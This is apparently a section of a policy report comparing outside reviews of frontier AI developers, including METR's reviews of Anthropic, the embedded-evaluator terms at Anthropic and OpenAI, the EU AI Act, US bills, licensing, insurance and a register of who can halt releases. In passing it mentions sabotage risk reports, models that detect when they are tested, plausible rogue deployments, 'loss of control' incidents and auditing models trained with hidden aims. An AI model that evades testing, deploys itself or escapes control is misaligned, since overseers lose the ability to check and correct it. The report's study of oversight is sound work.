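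### Comparing the reviews

| Review | What the reviewers saw | Time and people | What the developer controlled | Verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 (METR) | Unredacted report, internal review, staff answers | About ten weeks; a small team | Checked the text before publication; changed nothing | Agreed | Anthropic corrected and revised its report |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 (METR) | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | About four weeks; a small team | Could veto publication; had one point reworded | Agreed, with doubts about the tests | Anthropic revised its report |
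| DeepMind safety case, April 2026 | Published documents | Three months; six people part-time | Could comment on a draft | Argument too weak for a release decision | No known change |
| Automated research section, May 2026 (METR) | Confidential supplement and survey questions | About nine weeks; a small team | Could veto publication; changed nothing | Agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate | METR expected a correction to the survey result |
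| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 (METR) | Internal models and confidential information from four developers | One-month assessment period | Could withhold information or leave quietly | Small rogue deployments plausible | METR planned to repeat the exercise |
| Hugging Face inquiry, August 2026 | Internal material about the incident | Six days on site; three people | Decided how long the researchers could stay | No safety verdict to review | OpenAI later chose METR as an assessor |
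| Acceleration report and review, November 2026 (METR, as ETV Bharat reports) | Training data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | About eleven weeks for the main report | Redacted most of the best evidence | August report understated the speed-up | Anthropic said it had met its threshold |

The reviewers with the least access gave one of the harshest verdicts, while METR, with much more, mostly agreed with Anthropic. But the reviews asked different questions, so this contrast doesn't show that access makes reviewers lenient. The team reviewing DeepMind asked only whether the argument justified its conclusion. METR also asked whether the conclusion was true, and it could use evidence from outside the report. On the first question, METR's verdict on the survey in May was about as severe as the other team's verdict on DeepMind.

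Reviews with different levels of access also differed in developer, reviewers, subject and date, and there are too few of them to isolate the effect of access. All the developers cooperated to some extent, and most of the reviews were of Anthropic. Developers with more to hide may be missing from this record, like the Gujarat factories that filed no audit.

None of the reviewers had the power to block a model. The models in the DeepMind case and in Anthropic's pilot and Opus 4.6 reports were already in use, so the developers could accept criticism without losing sales. The corrections METR obtained were to documents. They show that Anthropic will fix an argument when a reviewer finds a fault in it, but they are weak evidence of how it would respond if METR refused to approve a model that was ready to sell.

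A developer could test fairly cheaply how access affects a review by having two teams assess the same risk report before a release. One team would see only the public text, while the other would see the full report and the data and could interview staff. If the developer agreed in advance to publish both verdicts, readers could see what the first team had missed.

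## What contracts, bills and laws let AI reviewers do

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports by invitation. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators a more permanent place inside their companies, and both have since announced detailed terms. Some governments have gone further and written reviewers' powers into law. Each agreement or law has to specify who picks, pays and can dismiss the reviewer, what the reviewer may see, who controls publication, whether the reviewer can stop a release, and who can overrule the reviewer.

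### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what others did. The evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

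Amodei suggested METR as an evaluator and compared the arrangement to bank supervision. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies. It also discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to such employees, whereas an accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside.

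That rule is practical in accountancy because there are plenty of accountants. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them know each other, so an equally strict rule might leave nobody to do the work. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement with an evaluator, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

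On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (roughly, "Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic"; Boero, 2026) concludes that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. That is truer of METR's conclusions than of its evidence, which Anthropic can still require it to redact. Anthropic made heavy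 redactions to METR's November report on the pace of research. However, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that this project was separate from the embedded programme, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it does not show how the company will apply the October terms.

The ban on customer data also prevents METR from taking a random sample of real conversations, which is one of the few ways to study a model that detects when it is being tested. Customers have good reason to want their conversations kept private, but Anthropic could let METR query automated summaries of them.

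These terms came out of a negotiation. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or access limits. METR has promised that its report will describe its own scope and limitations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

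Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
- METR, in the top tier, has employee-like access and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, where the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters. Anthropic has therefore kept the most control over publication on a subject where it has already admitted a mistake. Biology is also where careless publication could do the most harm. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom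 after the review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need to be independent and should hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, falls well short of independence. Anthropic chose Accenture in September, and the firm's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Accenture would suffer if Claude were unsafe, but it also advises other businesses on using AI and would gain little from alarming them.

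Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate AI. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, while METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If most of the world's evaluators came to work for firms that developers fund, a regulator might later struggle to find experts without such ties. Anthropic agrees that money from a common pool or a government would be better, but neither source exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that evaluators make the company's accountability easier to verify without reducing it.

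### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI, but they have much less freedom than METR's six at Anthropic. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will see relevant code, training data and results, and can query versions of a model saved partway through training. This access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods.

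The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can speak to, and Apollo can only suggest names. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

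If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the records, provided its access covered that monitor and that weekend. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it could not report what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep any true statement out of the report if the records Apollo can see do not prove it.

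The rule on unsolicited approaches probably matters more than who selects the interviewees. If five of 500 employees knew about a serious fault, Apollo would have only about a 19 per cent chance of meeting one of them, even if it could interview 20 people at random. It would be more likely to hear about the fault if one of the five came forward, but an employee who wants to report something in confidence is unlikely to do so if the assessor must first tell the employer.

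Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. That right may prove important because researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). In a licensing system, an inconclusive review would count against the developer, which has the burden of proof. In this pilot, OpenAI can release its models whatever Apollo concludes.

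The other three assessors have different terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey, and the two have still to agree the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.
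- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz remarks that Goodfire's work looks much like ordinary contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that its founders value their independence, but a reviewer whose owners might sell to the company under review has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

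Mowshowitz's main criticism is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Amodei's proposal treated as a central task. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replies that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for key safety claims. A narrow assessment can be thorough, but a company that chooses the questions can keep assessors away from its worst problem without withholding any documents.

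### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for two of the investigators. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration.

All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they had to negotiate after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI still tells critics of the programme that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

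The researchers lost their jobs, so they are not neutral witnesses, and outsiders cannot judge whether they broke a reasonable rule. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking freely to assessors, especially those who are unsure how much to say.

The law gives such employees limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators. A legislature could extend the protection to any reviewer the developer has officially appointed.

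### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors or evaluators, and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The accord may even have made a stronger promise easier to abandon, because a developer with two overlapping promises can point to the one it has kept. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-like access. The November terms plausibly provide the independent assessment the accord asks for, but they do not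 provide the access Altman promised.

That same week, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can produce evidence that an evaluator can't get under its contract, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and its employees to testify. But a lawsuit usually comes after the damage, and the documents may stay sealed for years.

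### Powers in law

The European Union gives a public body more power over AI developers than any of these agreements does. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a *general-purpose* model, one that can do many different tasks. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

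The AI Act lets the Commission order a model's withdrawal but does not require companies to get its approval before a release. Fines may be too small to deter them. A company with a turnover of €50 billion would risk at most €1.5 billion, and a few months' lead over its rivals could be worth more, so the order to withdraw a model is the greater threat. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, is part of the Commission, and the Commission also wants to attract AI investment to Europe. The Office's officials have no protection comparable to a central banker's fixed term, although EU courts can review their decisions.

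Developers can show that they comply with the act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They are exempt if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for an evaluator and cannot find one. Evaluators are scarce, so some developers could qualify for the second exemption.

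American law demands less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their assessments, but does not require them to use any. Another California bill, SB 813, began as a plan for the attorney general to license private bodies that would certify developers. Certification would be voluntary and would give developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and damage. Accounts of the bill's progress conflict, so it can't be relied on as law. AB 1405, from the same legislative session, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct.

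The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), like every other unfinished bill in Congress, will lapse when the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Illinois legislators have taken up outside review in SB 315, and Connecticut has turned to a pilot. A pilot could be more useful than a full scheme at this stage if it were run as an experiment. For example, the state could let half the participants choose their reviewer, assign one to the rest, and have a separate team repeat some of the work, as in Gujarat.

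| | Who picks and pays | What the reviewer may see | Who controls publication | Power to stop a release | Who can end or overrule the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic picks; METR takes no fee | Much of what Anthropic's risk staff see | METR, subject to redactions it can dispute | None | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI picks | Agreed models, claims and periods; approved staff | Apollo, subject to redactions and OpenAI's confirmation of what staff say | None | OpenAI |
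| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI picks | Selected models, tests and staff | Transluce, except on internal-only models | None | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Each company picks | Depends on each contract | Depends on each contract | None | Each company |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Documents, the model and its source code | The Commission, within secrecy rules | Restriction or withdrawal after release | EU courts |
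| SB 813, early version | The developer picks a licensed body | Depends on the licensed body's plan | The licensed body reports to the state | None; it can refuse a certificate | The attorney general, by revoking the licence |

Most of the reviewers in the table can publish something, but only the Commission can keep a model off the market. The Commission is also the only one that neither needs an invitation nor depends on a developer for its next assignment.

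### A public agency with a veto

Supporters of a licensing agency point to the race between developers, since a law can bind every company that sells in the country, while a contract binds only one. The Brookings proposal takes this approach. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 is a smaller step. It would require developers to take part in a government testing programme as a condition of deploying an advanced model, with fines for noncompliance starting at $1 million a day.

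Opponents think licensing would protect the largest companies. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) warns that licensing may be hard to administer and shut out smaller competitors, who can least afford the paperwork. Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, which made some people suspicious of the idea.

An agency can answer much of this criticism by covering only models that cost a great deal to train, since a company that spends a billion dollars on a training run can afford a safety case. But the cost of training a model with a given ability falls quickly, so the agency would have to lower the cost threshold regularly to avoid exempting dangerous models. Lowering it would bring in the smaller companies that the critics want to protect.

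A deeper problem for an American agency is the Supreme Court's ruling that the president can dismiss officials who exercise executive power. Supporters can reply that a veto is useful even in an agency the president controls, because the president would have to take public responsibility for approving a dangerous model. That is true only if the agency publishes its staff's recommendation before the president's appointees decide.

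### Competing licensed verifiers

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in regulation in 2019. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them, and every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments write rules too slowly and lack the technical staff to oversee AI, while private regulators would compete to invent better and cheaper ways of checking. The government would mainly watch the regulators and revoke the licences of those that failed.

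Fathom, a non-profit that supports SB 813, promotes a version in which developers volunteer for certification because it gives them some protection in court. Because of this protection, if a verifier wrongly passes a model, victims may find it harder to win compensation, and the developer has less reason to fix the fault.

Scholl objects that reviewers in such a market could become too lenient, as the credit rating agencies did before 2008. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can punish leniency because a verifier depends on its licence. In finance, the government could eventually detect leniency by counting defaults, but a licensing authority for AI cannot wait for catastrophes, so it needs another way to tell a good verifier from a lenient one.

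A licensing authority could test its verifiers by planting faults in models. Researchers have already done something similar, training a model with a hidden aim and asking teams of auditors to find it. A competent verifier might detect 90 per cent of planted faults and a careless one 50 per cent. If the authority gave each of them ten doctored models and required at least eight detections, the competent verifier would have a 93 per cent chance of passing and the careless one about 5 per cent. The verifiers must not know which models are doctored, so the authority would need developers' help to mix them with real ones. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones. Still, the authority would be able to see a score for each verifier, which it could not get from the market alone.

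The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, has published a plan to address the conflict of interest differently, by having separate bodies handle standards, tools and evaluation. A body that sets the standard, builds the test and grades the model has little reason to admit that its test misses a danger, while an evaluator who did not build the test can say so freely. Separation would also make it harder for a developer to influence the whole process through one friendly organisation.

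Dividing the work among several bodies risks a repeat of the Nimrod case, in which neither QinetiQ nor the ministry dealt with the hazards BAE had left open. A divided system would need one body to sign the final conclusion and take responsibility for any gaps between the others' work.

### An industry body on the FINRA model

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, favours an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join, and their fees fund it. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals.

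Such a body is attractive for AI because it could pay competitive salaries without waiting for a legislature to approve the money, and its staff could update tests as soon as they found a flaw. A dissatisfied developer also could not switch to a rival, as it could in a competitive market of verifiers.

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so few of them can threaten its budget or dominate its committees. If five frontier developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its income, and together they would supply most of the people who understood the technology. A law could fix the fees in advance, forbid members to withdraw and, as FINRA's rules do, give public representatives more board seats than the industry. These measures would remove the crudest forms of pressure, but the members could still agree on a standard that all of them already met.

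An AI review body modeled on FINRA would also face legal limits on private power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. A private AI body that blocked a model might similarly have to wait for an official to confirm its verdict, and the developer would then pressure that official.

### Liability insurers as reviewers

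An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a financial reason to prevent them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866 when boilers often exploded, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured. Supporters of AI insurance hope the same motive would make reviewers strict without making them hostile to the technology, since an insurer needs customers to earn money but can go bankrupt if it accepts all of them.

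In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers often do little to reduce risk, because good inspection is expensive and competitors can benefit from what it reveals. The problem is worse for AI catastrophes, because the harm can far exceed what a policy pays. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $2 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $200 million a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $5 billion has an expected loss of only $500,000 a year, so it would not spend $10 million on a proper review even if the review could remove the danger.

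In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award extra damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked an uninsurable disaster. If this model had a one-in-20 chance each year of such an accident, damages of $4 billion would bring the developer's expected annual cost to the full $200 million. The insurer would then cover an event common enough to price and worth paying to prevent.

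This depends on courts recognising a near miss and estimating how bad it could have been, largely from the developer's evidence. Insurers could also refuse to sell the policies. If the law required insurance, a refusal would amount to a veto by a private company that owed the public no explanation.

### A body that only publishes who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* calls on developers to name the person who can stop a system and to show that the power is real. In the least ambitious design, which follows from this demand, a small public office could keep a register. For each frontier model, it would list who can halt training or release, who can dismiss that person, when anyone last used the power, and which decisions changed after a challenge.

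Such an office would not need a laboratory, and it could start long before anyone agreed on how to test a model for rare dangers. It would also show differences that are unclear from press releases. The term "embedded evaluator" covers both METR's six people at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI. In both cases, the office would list someone at the company as the person who can stop a release.

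A register would not itself stop a release, but its defenders can argue that others would act on it. An insurer could charge more where nobody independent could halt a release, and a government department could refuse to buy the model. Companies might respond by appointing someone with an impressive title and no real support, so the record of how reviewers have used their powers matters more than the title. Even that record can mislead. Before November 2023, a register would have correctly listed OpenAI's board as able to dismiss the chief executive, but the entry would not have shown that he would be back within five days of being dismissed.
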